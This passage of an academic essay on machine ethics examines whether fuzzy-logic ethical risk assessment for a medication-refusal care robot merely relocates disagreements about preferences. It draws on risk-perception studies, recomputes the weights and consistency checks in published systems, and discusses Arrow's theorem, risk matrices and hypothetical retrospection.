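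In 2000, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues published experiments in which participants judged a hospital administrator. He could either pay a million dollars for a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or spend the money on equipment and salaries. Participants thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he then saved the boy. When he had to choose between two boys who both needed the operation, they thought better of him for deliberating. Tetlock calls the first kind of choice a taboo trade-off and the second a tragic one.

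People who refuse to compare a life with any sum of money do not have a complete preference ordering, and those who say that no sum could ever be enough reject continuity. Both responses count against expected utility as a description of how people judge, and against any fuzzy system that scores every harm on the same scale from 0 to 100, as *ff4ERA* does. People also care how someone reached a decision, as in the administrator's case, and no description of the outcome contains that information.

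Refusals to accept a harm for any benefit may be less absolute than they sound. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that many people who said no benefit could justify a particular harm accepted it when its probability or amount was small enough. People may say "never" to tell others which trades they would be ashamed to consider.

### Two ideas of risk

In studies that Paul Slovic summarised in 1987, members of the League of Women Voters, college students and a small group of professional risk assessors ranked 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky.

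| | League members | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The experts' rankings followed the number of deaths a year. Lay people ranked nuclear power as the riskiest hazard, even though they gave it the lowest figure of all when Slovic and his colleagues asked them to estimate deaths in an average year. Their rankings followed other features, above all whether the hazard was dreaded, uncontrollable, imposed on people or capable of killing many at once, and whether it was new and poorly understood.

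Slovic concluded that lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts, and that it includes concerns policy should take into account. This is persuasive for consent and catastrophe, but less so for dread, which people may attach to a word like "radiation" whatever the dose. The contrast between experts and the public is also weaker than the table suggests. The study included only 15 experts, and Gene Rowe and George Wright, who reviewed the later studies in 2001, found little good evidence of a general difference.

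Feelings can also link judgments that ought to be separate. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, 2021) reports two large studies testing an earlier finding that people who learn that a technology is riskier also judge it less useful, and people who learn that it is more useful judge it less risky. The studies found a strong negative link between the two judgments across three technologies. There is no general reason for such a link, and with medicines the opposite is often true, since doctors prescribe drugs with serious side effects only when they do a lot of good. When a nurse gives the robot ratings of a drug's dangers and benefits, both ratings may therefore reflect a single feeling about the drug.

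### Changing one's mind

One way to tell a mistake from a considered view is to show people the rule they have broken. Slovic and Tversky did this for Allais's gambles in 1974. They gave students written arguments on both sides, and most of those who had broken the independence axiom kept to their choices. In 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got a different result. They asked people which axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries and pointed out any conflicts. Many people wanted to follow the standard axioms and revised their choices to fit. These participants had already endorsed the rule, which may explain part of the difference. People therefore consider some of their violations mistakes, but stand by others even after the rule is explained.

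People may also have had no settled preference to be mistaken about. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in three chance of saving all 600. In the group that read this description, 72 per cent chose the certain option. In another group, which read the same options described by the number who would die, 22 per cent chose it. The wording of the chances can have a similar effect. Wallsten and Budescu describe people who ranked gambles mostly by their prizes when a forecaster gave the chances in words, and mostly by the chances when the forecaster gave them in numbers. So a nurse who reads that a relapse is "unlikely" and would mean "five days in hospital" may give more weight to the five days than one who reads "8 per cent" instead of "unlikely".

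In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people's preferences between two bets can reverse depending on how they are asked. They had 173 students choose between a high chance of a small prize and a low chance of a large one, for several pairs of bets, and later asked for the lowest price at which the students would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected careless experimenting and repeated the test in 1979 with real money and tighter controls, but the reversals remained. Patients may therefore rank two treatments one way when asked to choose between them and the opposite way when asked to put a value on each.

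## Whether fuzzy methods only move the problem to preference orderings

If patients can rank two treatments in opposite orders depending on the question, then any method that takes their ranking as input depends on the question too. According to the relocation argument, fuzzy methods take the disputed ranking as input and return it as output. Nobody seems to have published the argument in full, but its parts are in print. Fujita and Smarandache (2026), in *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods*, treat fuzzy ethical decision making as one case of choosing between options by several criteria. Such methods use weights for the criteria, among other inputs, to produce a ranking, and the survey lists fourteen ways to obtain the weights. Lorkowski and Kreinovich, in *Likert-Type Fuzzy Uncertainty from a Traditional Decision Making Viewpoint*, conclude that membership degrees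 "incorporate both probability and utility information". If so, some of a person's preferences enter the calculation before anybody sets a weight.

Put together, the parts give this argument:

1. A fuzzy method grades each harm separately, such as harm to the patient's health and pressure on her will.
2. To act, the robot has to compare harms of different kinds.
3. The comparison comes from membership functions, weights and a method of defuzzification, all of which people choose.
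4. That comparison is what people disagreed about.
5. Therefore the fuzzy method does not settle the disagreement but moves it into the inputs.

The robot can sometimes act without comparing different kinds of harm. If asking later puts less pressure on the patient than asking now, and is no worse for her health, it is the better choice however health and autonomy are weighted. The argument matters only when one option is better for her health and the other for her autonomy.

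People also disagree about things other than the comparison. The two nurses in the first section agreed about the harms and their likelihood, but not about which risks a carer may let a patient choose to run. A method that only scores harms has no input for that disagreement and so leaves it out, which is worse than moving it. Dyoub and Lisi come close to leaving it out when they advise designers to concentrate on recognising ethical risks instead of on the theories that justify calling something ethical. But the experts who supply their rules need some view about what a carer may do before they can write any.

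### Squaring the degrees

Suppose a designer scores two options, asking a patient later and asking her now, by how much they pressure her and how much they harm her health. Asking later scores 0.3 for pressure and 0.9 for harm. Asking now scores 0.62 for both. A second designer squares every score.

| Option | Pressure | Health | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask later | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
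| Ask now | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Ask later, squared | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Ask now, squared | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

When the degrees are averaged, asking now is worse on the first designer's scale and asking later is worse on the second's. Yet the two designers agree about the order of any two cases of pressure and any two cases of harm to health, because squaring never changes which of two degrees is larger. Squaring is also common in fuzzy logic. In the 1970s Zadeh proposed squaring the degree of a word to get the degree of the same word with "very" in front. The designers might differ only in that one graded "harmful" and the other "very harmful".

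Equal weights are also a choice. If pressure has weight w and health has weight 1 − w, asking later scores 0.9 − 0.6w on the first scale, which is above 0.62 when w is below about 0.47. A designer who gave pressure 45 per cent of the weight would therefore get the opposite result from one who gave it half, even on the same scale.

Taking the maximum avoids the first problem. Asking later has the worse maximum both before and after squaring, and the same holds for any change of scale that keeps the order of the degrees and applies equally to both harms. *A Review of Fuzzy Sets in Decision Sciences* points to the potential of qualitative methods, and the maximum is the simplest of them, since it uses only the order of the degrees. But it compares 0.9 for health with 0.62 for pressure, so it assumes that the two harms share a scale. If the designer raises only the health degrees to the fifth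 power, 0.9 becomes 0.59 and 0.62 becomes 0.09. The order of the health degrees is unchanged, but asking later now has a maximum of 0.59 while asking now still has 0.62, so asking now becomes the worse option. The maximum also ignores everything except the worst harm, so an option with degrees of 0.9 and 0 ties with one that has 0.9 for both.

Lorkowski and Kreinovich propose a rule for assigning values to labels such as "low" and "high", so that nobody has to choose the numbers. They consider every way to give the labels increasing values, treat all of these as equally probable, and average each label's values. With two labels and values in steps of 0.1, there are 55 possible pairs, and the lower label averages 0.3. As the steps get finer, the averages approach 1/3 and 2/3 for two labels, and 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 for three.

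The rule removes the choice of numbers, but it makes the choice of labels more important. With "low", "medium" and "high", an option with low pressure and high harm to health averages 0.5, and so does an option with two mediums. Suppose we add the label "fairly high" between "medium" and "high", although it applies to neither option. The four labels now get 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the options are no longer tied, and the first averages 0.5 while the second averages 0.4.

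### From three magnitudes to a ranking

These examples are artificial, so it is worth following a published system to its end. For the patient who refuses her medicine, the fuzzy rules of *ff4ERA* give magnitudes of 78 for physical harm, 25 for violating her autonomy and 65 for loss of trust. Dyoub and colleagues then multiply each magnitude by a certainty factor and a weight:

score = magnitude × certainty × weight.

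A certainty factor combines an expert's confidence in a rule with the degree of belief in its inputs. The rule for physical harm applies if severity, blood pressure or temperature is high. The degrees of belief in these conditions are 0.62, 0.34 and 0.79, and the expert's confidence in the rule is 0.8. The certainty factor is the largest degree of belief times the confidence, 0.79 × 0.8 = 0.632. The same calculation gives 0.72 × 0.9 = 0.648 for autonomy and 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525 for trust.

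Oddly, the factor for autonomy makes the robot give the patient's autonomy a higher priority when there is greater certainty that her autonomy is in little danger. The factor comes from a rule that if her competence is low or her refusal is unclear, the risk to her autonomy is *low*. Its value, 0.648, is the certainty of that conclusion, and the autonomy score is multiplied by it. If the degree of belief that her refusal is unclear rose from 0.72 to 1, the certainty would rise to 0.9. With Dyoub and colleagues' weight of 0.282, the autonomy score would then rise from 4.57 to 6.3 and overtake trust, which scores 4.95.

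For physical harm, the multiplication lowers the risk score as doubt about the rule grows. When Dyoub and colleagues reduce the expert's confidence in the rule from 1 to 0, the score falls from about 45 to 0, which they count as evidence that the system behaves properly. But an expert's lack of confidence in a rule about blood pressure does not show that the patient is safe. A cautious nurse might do the opposite and treat a poorly understood danger as more urgent. Choosing to multiply is therefore an ethical judgment about how far doubt should reduce the risk score.

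### The weights and an innocent expert

The weights come from the fuzzy analytic hierarchy process. An expert compares the risks in pairs, using phrases that each stand for a low, a middle and a high number. "Moderate importance" is 2, 3 and 4, and "strong importance" is 4, 5 and 6. For simplicity, Dyoub and colleagues assume a single expert, who considers physical harm moderately more important than autonomy and strongly more important than trust, and autonomy moderately more important than trust. The following table shows these judgments using the middle numbers. The geometric mean of each row is the cube root of the product of its three entries.

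| Risk | Against physical harm | Against autonomy | Against trust | Geometric mean | Mean as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Autonomy | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Trust | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The entries in the autonomy row multiply to 1, so the cube root is 1, not 1.15. The trust row is also wrong. The next step divides each mean by the total, using the low, middle and high numbers, and averages the results. With correct arithmetic, the weights are about 0.63 for physical harm, 0.26 for autonomy and 0.11 for trust, whereas Dyoub and colleagues have 0.573, 0.282 and 0.145.

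The table shows how the scores change with different weights when the magnitudes and certainty factors stay the same. The last row uses the weights of a different expert, who considers autonomy strongly more important than each of the other two risks, and those two equally important.

| Weights for harm, autonomy, trust | Physical harm | Autonomy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.573, 0.282, 0.145 (as printed) | 28.2 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
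| 0.63, 0.26, 0.11 (corrected) | 31.0 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Equal | 16.4 | 5.4 | 11.4 |
| 0.14, 0.71, 0.14 (autonomy first) | 7.1 | 11.6 | 4.9 |

Correcting the weights puts autonomy above trust, which reverses the published order. (With the magnitudes recalculated earlier, 82.5, 19.4 and 59.8, trust is narrowly ahead again, by 3.4 to 3.3.) The last row matters more for the relocation argument because it contains no mistake. The patient, her blood pressure and the fuzzy rules are unchanged, and the system now ranks her autonomy first because the expert does. Dyoub and colleagues describe their scores as "a clear priority ordering without manual weighting", but somebody had to decide that physical harm was moderately more important than autonomy.

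Their method uses a consistency ratio to check the expert's judgments. If physical harm is three times as important as autonomy, and autonomy three times as important as trust, then physical harm should be nine times as important as trust, but this expert rated it five times as important. The check uses the largest eigenvalue of the table of comparisons, which for three risks equals 3 when the judgments are perfectly consistent and exceeds 3 when they are not. Here it is 3.04. Subtracting 3 and dividing by 2 gives 0.019. Dividing that by 0.58, the average for random judgments, gives a ratio of about 0.03, which is acceptable because it is below 0.10.

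Dyoub and colleagues miscalculate the ratio they use to check whether the expert's judgments are consistent. In one step, they add 0.573, 3 × 0.282 and 5 × 0.145 and get 2.274 instead of 2.144. They report a ratio of 0.69 and conclude that the judgments are inconsistent and may need revision, although the judgments were fine. They then use the weights anyway.

A good ratio does not mean that the expert is right, either. The expert who puts autonomy first has a ratio of exactly 0, better than the first expert's. Two nurses who disagree with each other may both pass the check, because it tests whether each person's own judgments are consistent.

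### How much the weights matter

Dyoub and colleagues test the weights by adding small random errors to the expert's comparisons 500 times. They report that the weights stay close to 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15, with trust scoring slightly higher than autonomy on average. However, in all five samples they print, the weights are close to the corrected ones and autonomy scores higher than trust, by 4.18 to 3.51 in the first.

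Whichever figures are right, the test covers only small errors. The random changes have a standard deviation of 0.2, while the expert's comparisons are 3 and 5. One person answering the same questions on different days might vary by roughly that much. A nurse who thinks autonomy matters more than health would replace the 3 with 1/3 or less, and small random changes around 3 would not represent her view.

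They also run a Sobol analysis on the score for physical harm, which varies all the inputs at once and calculates how much of the variation in the score each one explains. An input's share "alone" leaves out its interactions with other inputs, and its total share includes them.

| Input | Share alone | Share with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 10% | 30% |
| Mental state | 0.5% | 2% |
| Blood pressure | 12% | 27% |
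| Temperature | 10% | 26% |
| Certainty factor | 25% | 28% |
| Weight | 16% | 19% |

In the abstract, Dyoub and colleagues say that this analysis highlights the "dominant influence" of expert weights and certainty factors, and in the discussion they attribute more than 60 per cent of the variation to the two together. In their table, the two account for 42 per cent, and severity has the largest share when interactions are included. In the discussion they also call the expert weight the most influential input and give its share as 26.5 per cent alone and 37.6 per cent with interactions, which doesn't match the table.

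The figures in the table are more believable. The score is a product, so a factor explains more of the score's variation the more it varies relative to its average. The certainty factor ranges from 0.5 to 1, a third either side of its average, and the weight ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, about a quarter either side. The certainty factor should therefore explain more than the weight, as it does in the table.

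Those ranges also limit what we can learn about disagreement from the analysis. Everyone in it gives physical harm a weight of at least 0.4. If the weight instead ranged from 0.1 to 0.8, which would include the expert who puts autonomy first, the share due to the weight alone would rise from 16 to nearly 60 per cent. The analysis also covers only one score, not the order of the three, so it cannot show how often a different weight would change the robot's priority.

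So the system partly supports the relocation argument. An expert's ranking can decide the outcome, as the row for autonomy shows. But the patient's condition also has a large effect, which it would not have if the system merely reproduced the expert's ranking.

### Making the choice visible

Defenders of fuzzy methods can accept all this and still call it progress because, as with expected harm, writing down the inputs helps people locate a disagreement. Two nurses who each fill in the table of comparisons may find that they disagree only on physical harm against autonomy, where one writes 3 and the other 1/5. They can then debate that comparison or refer it to the hospital's ethics committee.

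This is a strong reply. The errors in *ff4ERA*'s weights support it, as the errors in its magnitudes did, because an outsider can recompute a printed table but not a nurse's hunch.

But the choice is visible only to someone who looks at the inputs. A carer who sees "physical harm 28.25, autonomy violation 4.57" on a screen can't tell that the scores would have been 7.1 and 11.6 if a different expert had filled in the table. A hospital that shows only the scores therefore hides the choice more than an openly stated opinion would. The reply succeeds only if the people affected can see the comparisons and know what would change if they disagreed.

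### Ranking without complete numbers

Another reply is that orderings are easier to obtain than numbers. Most people would struggle to rate how bad a missed dose is on a scale from 0 to 100, but can say whether it is worse than being woken at night. Roubens (1996) surveys methods for options with fuzzy evaluations and concentrates on comparing the options in pairs, because this treats different kinds of evaluation the same way.

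A fuzzy preference relation takes the idea further. For each pair of options, it gives the degree to which the first is at least as good as the second. The two degrees for a pair need not add up to 1. If both are high, the options are about equally good, and if both are low, they are hard to compare. Here is a possible relation for the robot's three actions, where each number says how far the action on the left is at least as good as the one above:

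| | Ask now | Ask later | Accept the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask now | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ask later | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Accept the refusal | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

A common rule, which Sergei Orlovsky proposed in 1978, scores each option as 1 minus the largest margin by which another option beats it. Nothing beats asking later, so it scores 1. Asking later beats accepting the refusal by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and asking now by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so these score 0.7 and 0.5. The robot asks later, even though asking now and accepting are hard to compare, with preference degrees of only 0.3 and 0.2. Being able to choose without settling that comparison is an advantage over a system that needs a single number for everything.

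Fuzzy relations also help with the first section's puzzle about delaying a dose minute by minute. Suppose giving the dose a minute later is always at least as good to degree 0.999. Łukasiewicz's version of transitivity requires only that if A is at least as good as B to degree x, and B as C to degree y, then A is at least as good as C to degree x + y − 1 or more. The guaranteed degree therefore falls by 0.001 with each minute and reaches 0 after 1,000 minutes, so we need not accept that the long delay is harmless. If the rule used the smaller of x and y instead of x + y − 1, the degree would still have to be at least 0.999 after 1,000 minutes, and the puzzle would return.

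As with partial orderings, the advantage disappears when the top options are hard to compare. Suppose the robot has to leave in ten minutes and cannot ask later. Asking now beats accepting by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so Orlovsky's rule scores asking now at 1 and accepting at 0.9, and the robot asks now. The low degrees meant that neither ranking had much support, but subtracting one from the other still produced a winner. A designer can tell the robot to call a nurse when both degrees are low, but she then has to decide what counts as low.

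### Does the argument apply to everything?

The argument that fuzzy methods only relocate the problem also applies to the other logics. Somebody had to rank rule 3 above rule 2 in the care robot's two-valued rules, and somebody had to say how many mouth ulcers are as bad as a death before expected harm could be calculated. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also starts from a ranking of gambles. If depending on a human ranking disqualifies a method, it disqualifies all of these, as well as a nurse's unaided judgment, which depends on her own preferences.

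This reply shows that the argument gives no reason to prefer another logic merely because that logic is not fuzzy. But fuzzy degrees still differ from utilities, as the squaring example shows. Two utility scales for the same person can differ only by a positive linear change, which never alters which of two averages is higher. If we halve every degree in the example and add 0.2, asking later averages 0.5 and asking now averages 0.51, so asking now is still worse.

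Squaring a person's utilities is a mistake we can detect by checking the results against her preferences. Suppose she is indifferent between a mild illness for certain and an even chance of full health or a severe illness. If full health counts as harm 0 and the severe illness as harm 1, the mild illness must be 0.5. Squaring makes it 0.25, which wrongly implies that she prefers the mild illness to the gamble. A designer can't use a similar check to decide whether a missed dose is "harmful" to degree 0.5 or 0.25 unless he first says what the degree is supposed to predict. Wallsten and Budescu could check their curves for words like "unlikely" against people's later bids, but ethical risk scores have had no such test.

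### A small improvement

A critic can go further and say that some pairs of options have no correct ranking. The best-known argument for this is the small-improvement argument, which Joseph Raz used in the 1980s and Ruth Chang later developed. It begins with two options so different that neither seems better.

Suppose a nurse has thought carefully about accepting the patient's refusal and about asking again, and finds neither better than the other. If the two options were equally good, any improvement to one, however small, would make it the better of the two. Now suppose the robot asks again and brings a glass of the patient's favourite juice. That is clearly better than asking again without the juice. Yet the nurse may still not think it better than accepting the refusal, because juice seems the wrong sort of thing to settle a question about the patient's right to decide. In that case,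 the two original options were not equally good, even though neither was better.

No method that gives each option a single score can represent this. If accepting and asking have different scores, one of them is better. If they have the same score and the juice improves one of them, that option becomes the better one. This is true whether the score is an average of fuzzy degrees, a centroid or an expected harm.

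Some philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others think the nurse simply does not know which is better, and that the juice makes too little difference to remove her doubt. John Broome suggested in the 1990s that "better than" is vague, so that in the middle of the range it is neither true nor false that one option is better.

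Broome's suggestion ought to appeal to a fuzzy logician, though Broome was not defending fuzzy logic, because it makes the comparison naturally a matter of degree. A fuzzy preference relation can assign a low degree to the preference in each direction and raise one slightly for the juice. This describes the nurse's judgment better than a score does. But if the robot then applies Orlovsky's rule, that slight rise can still determine what it does, despite the nurse's hesitation.

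### Three harms in a circle

A designer might hope to avoid the weights by asking only for the order of the options with respect to each harm. These orders are often easy to agree on. Suppose everyone accepts the following ones:

| Harm | Least harmful | Middle | Most harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| To health | Ask now | Ask later | Accept |
| To autonomy | Accept | Ask now | Ask later |
| To trust | Ask later | Accept | Ask now |

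Asking later is the worst option here for autonomy, because it reopens a decision the patient thought was closed, but the best for trust, because it shows that the robot took in what the patient said and is still looking after them.

A natural rule is to prefer the option that is less harmful in more respects. Under this rule, asking now beats asking later on health and autonomy, asking later beats accepting on health and trust, and accepting beats asking now on autonomy and trust. The resulting preferences are circular, like the stamp collector's, although nothing is wrong with any of the three orders.

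Another rule gives two points to the least harmful option in each respect and one to the middle option, so the three options tie with three points each. Suppose there is a fourth option, asking the patient now in front of her visitors, which is slightly worse for her health than asking in private, better for it than asking later, and worst for her autonomy and for trust. If the options now get three, two, one and no points for each harm, from least to most harmful, asking now in private gets six, asking later and accepting get five each, and asking in front of visitors gets two. The new option is worse than asking in private in every respect, so nobody would choose it, but adding it breaks the tie in favour of asking in private.

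In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is not just bad luck with two rules. His theorem was about voters, but the mathematics is the same if harms take the place of voters. With at least three options, no rule that uses only the separate orders can do all of the following:

- produce a complete and transitive ranking, whatever the separate orders are;
- rank one option above another if it is less harmful in every respect;
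- rank any two options by looking only at how those two compare in each respect;
- avoid letting one harm decide every comparison.

The first rule fails because it can rank the options in a circle, and the points rule fails because an irrelevant option can change the result. Giving the harms unequal votes does not help much. With the corrected weights from *ff4ERA*, physical harm would have 63 per cent of the votes and would always decide the result, which the last condition rules out.

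Economists have known since the 1980s that fuzzy preferences offer a way around the theorem. Let the degree to which one option is at least as good as another be the share of harms on which it does better. Asking now is then at least as good as asking later to degree 2/3, asking later is at least as good as accepting to degree 2/3, and asking now is at least as good as accepting to degree 1/3. This relation satisfies Łukasiewicz's version of transitivity, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. It compares each pair on its own, and no single harm decides everything. The fuzzy relation therefore avoids the contradiction, but each action loses to one of the others by the same margin, so Orlovsky's rule scores all three at 2/3 and leaves the robot with a three-way tie.

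The other way out is to let the rule use how much worse one option is than another, as well as the orders, and compare those amounts across harms. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to such a rule, and a weighted sum is one example. But the designer needs a common scale for health, autonomy and trust, and two designers who agree about every separate order can still choose scales that give opposite results, as the squaring example showed. Orderings are easier to ask for than numbers because they leave out the information needed for the decision.

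### What a weight means

Fuzzy methods can show when a disagreement about preferences doesn't affect the result, so the relocation argument is too strong in claiming that they only move the problem to preference orderings. In *ff4ERA*, magnitude times certainty comes to 49.3 for physical harm, 16.2 for autonomy and 34.1 for trust. Physical harm therefore comes first unless somebody gives autonomy more than 3.04 times the weight of physical harm, or trust more than 1.44 times. If one nurse thinks autonomy is half as important as physical harm and another thinks it is twice as important, the system will still put physical harm first for both, as long as neither exceeds the limit for trust. The nurses still disagree about autonomy, but they have learned that this doesn't change the priority in this case.

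The more serious problem is that it is unclear what the nurses mean by "twice as important". If the designer expresses the magnitudes as fractions of 1 and squares them, autonomy now needs more than 9.5 times the weight of physical harm to come first. An expert who considers autonomy five times as important gets autonomy as the priority on the first scale and physical harm on the second, even though her opinion has not changed. Dyoub and colleagues have experts compare types of risk in general, which does not establish how many points of pressure are as bad as one point of illness.

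A designer could do better by asking whether the nurse would accept an increase in pressure from one given level to another if it reduced the chance of a hospital stay from 5 per cent to 2. If the designer changes the scale, he can recalculate the weight from her answer, and the ranking of those two options stays the same. Two nurses who answer differently can also know exactly what they disagree about. But their answers describe what they would trade for a change in probability, so a fuzzy method that relied on such answers would get its weights from the same source as expected utility.

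## What follows for automated ethical assessment

The European Union's AI Act regulates artificial intelligence by the risks it poses. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity but does not include a formula. Assessors can combine the two in different ways and so rank the same risks differently. Suppose missing a dose of one drug carries a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 10, and missing a dose of another carries a 2 per cent chance of a harm of 200. An assessor who multiplies probability by severity gets 5 and 4, so she ranks the first drug as riskier. An assessor who compares severity first and uses probability only to break ties ranks the second drug as riskier.

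Official guidance also leaves much of the work to the assessor. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in EU institutions, lists technical controls for risks such as unfairness and inaccuracy in AI systems. It does not rank the risks by likelihood or severity, and it tells institutions to carry out their own assessments.

### A grid that ranks risks backwards

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell contains a rating such as "low" or "medium". A matrix needs no exact probabilities and is easy to read.

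Suppose a hospital scores the chance and harm of each risk from 0 to 1. It rates a risk as low if both scores are below 0.5, high if both are above, and medium otherwise.

| Risk to the patient | Chance | Harm | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| A fall | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| A serious relapse | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

The fall has the lowest rating, but its expected harm is more than twice that of either other risk. For each of these risks, chance and harm add up to 0.75. Among all risks with that sum, expected harm is above 0.125 when both numbers are below 0.5, and below 0.125 when one of them is above 0.5. The matrix rates the first group "low" and the second "medium", so it gets every comparison between the two groups wrong, while tossing a coin would get half of them right.

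The risk analyst Tony Cox (not the physicist of Cox's theorem) proved in 2008 that a risk matrix can misrank risks. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that this can happen even when likelihood and severity are unrelated, and that a matrix can do worse than a random ranking when more severe harms are less likely. That pattern is common in medicine, where mild side effects usually outnumber fatal ones. A finer grid reduces the errors, but two risks in the same cell can still differ greatly.

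These are errors only by the standard of expected harm. Somebody who gives rare disasters extra weight could defend rating the relapse above the fall, but the same reasoning would not also justify rating nausea above the fall. The problem may also be smaller in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu built a matrix for infections from tainted blood transfusions, using real data in which the more severe harms were rarer, and confirmed that the problem occurs but has limited practical extent. They also think a matrix can help people discuss which risks are high and which are low, a more modest use than deciding what a robot does.

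### Passing with one viewpoint

A matrix contains somebody's ordering of risks, usually unattributed. Dyoub and Lisi instead write down several orderings and check the robot's decisions against each in fEDM+, the 2026 version of their fuzzy system for the patient who refuses her medicine. They built three viewpoints, under which different actions are acceptable depending on the risk to her health.

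| Viewpoint | Most important duty | Accept refusal | Ask later | Ask now | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient advocate | Autonomy | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 | Above 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Clinician | Nonmaleficence | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6 or above | 0.15 |
| Ethics board | Beneficence | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 | Above 0.7 | 0.20 |

Two formulas measure agreement. Let s(a) be the degree to which the system recommends action a, and r(a) the degree to which a viewpoint expects it. Then

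action agreement = Σ s(a) × r(a) / max(largest s, largest r).

The second formula concerns the duties. Each rule in the system carries the names of the duties it serves, and a duty's score is the sum, over the rules behind the decision that serve it, of the degree to which the rule applies times its certainty factor. Each viewpoint ranks the duties in pairs, and

order agreement = pairs the system scores in the right order / all ranked pairs.

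A decision passes a viewpoint if both numbers are at least 1 minus that viewpoint's tolerance. The system is valid if, for every possible input, its decision passes at least one viewpoint.

The test is weak because a decision only has to pass under one viewpoint. Adding a viewpoint can therefore turn a failure into a pass, but not the reverse. A manufacturer whose robot fails could add a viewpoint that approves of the robot's decision. Dyoub and Lisi want only legitimate stakeholders to count, but then somebody has to decide who is legitimate.

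Each decision can also be acceptable from at least one viewpoint when no single viewpoint accepts them all. Suppose the robot asks now when the risk is 0.65 and asks later when it is 0.75. The clinician accepts the first decision and the advocate accepts the second. But the robot is more insistent with the patient in less danger, and none of the three viewpoints accepts both decisions.

Requiring every viewpoint to agree has the opposite fault, because it can rule out every action. At a risk of 0.65, for example, the clinician accepts only asking now, while the other two accept only asking later. A majority rule would choose asking later, but whoever picks the viewpoints would then have a lot of influence over the result.

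The action formula has a fault of its own. If a viewpoint expects a single action to degree 1, the formula reduces to the degree the system gives that action and ignores what else the system recommends. A system that recommended all three actions to degree 0.9 would score 0.9 with everybody, enough even for the strict clinician. (The formula can also go above 1, although Dyoub and Lisi describe it as running from 0 to 1. If the system and the viewpoint both give all three actions degree 1, it returns 3.)

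In Dyoub and Lisi's example, the system asks now when the risk is 63.1 per cent, and scores 0.81 with the clinician, 0.49 with the advocate and 0.49 with the board. All three reject the decision, including the clinician, who wanted that action but needed a score of 0.85. Dyoub and Lisi suggest raising the certainty factor of the rule for asking now from 0.9 to 0.95, and of the rule for asking later from 0.7 to 0.9. If the 0.81 comes from the first rule, the clinician's score rises to 0.855 and passes. But the change strengthens the rules for two rival actions, so the system's scores improve with people who want opposite things. A certainty factor is supposed to record how confident an expert is in a rule, and it no longer does that if a designer adjusts it until the test passes.

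The separate viewpoints did improve the system in one respect. All three mention the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, and comparing the lists of inputs showed that the original model had left these out. A hospital could keep that comparison and the three separate scores, but drop the rule that one supporting viewpoint is enough.

### Looking back from each outcome

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed "hypothetical retrospection", which judges a risky choice by imagining each way it might turn out and asking whether, looking back, the choice was a mistake given what one knew when making it. In his example, someone chooses between an apple and a coin toss for a holiday in Hawaii. If she tosses and loses, she can still say that an even chance of the holiday was worth more than an apple. She has no such defence for taking the apple and giving up a good chance of the holiday.

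Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned this into a program. For every possible outcome, the program constructs an argument that the action leading to it was acceptable. An outcome of a rival action defeats that argument if the answer to two questions is yes:

1. Did the rival outcome do better by some moral theory?
2. Did the rival action have better prospects by that theory beforehand?

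An action's acceptability is 1 minus the total probability of its defeated outcomes, and the program chooses the action with the highest acceptability.

Their test case is a university library's software. A student is revising the night before a test, and the software can tell from other students' loans that one book is very useful. Recommending it would use their data without consent. If the software recommends the book, there is a 0.6 chance that the student uses it. She passes with probability 0.7 if she does and 0.3 if she does not, so her overall chance of passing is

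0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54,

compared with 0.3 if the software keeps quiet. There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students find out.

Suppose only passing counts. If the software doesn't recommend the book and the student fails, she can complain that a recommendation might have led to a pass and would have given her a better chance of one. Both claims are true, so this outcome, which has probability 0.7, is indefensible. If the software recommends the book and she still fails, she can't make the same complaint, because not recommending it might have led to a pass but would have given her a worse chance. Recommending the book has acceptability 1, and not recommending it has acceptability 0.3.

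| What counts | Recommending | Keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Passing (+1) | 1 | 0.3 |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−1) | 1 | 0.3 |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−5) | 0.51 | 1 |
| Passing (+1), and a ban on misusing data | 0 | 0.3 |

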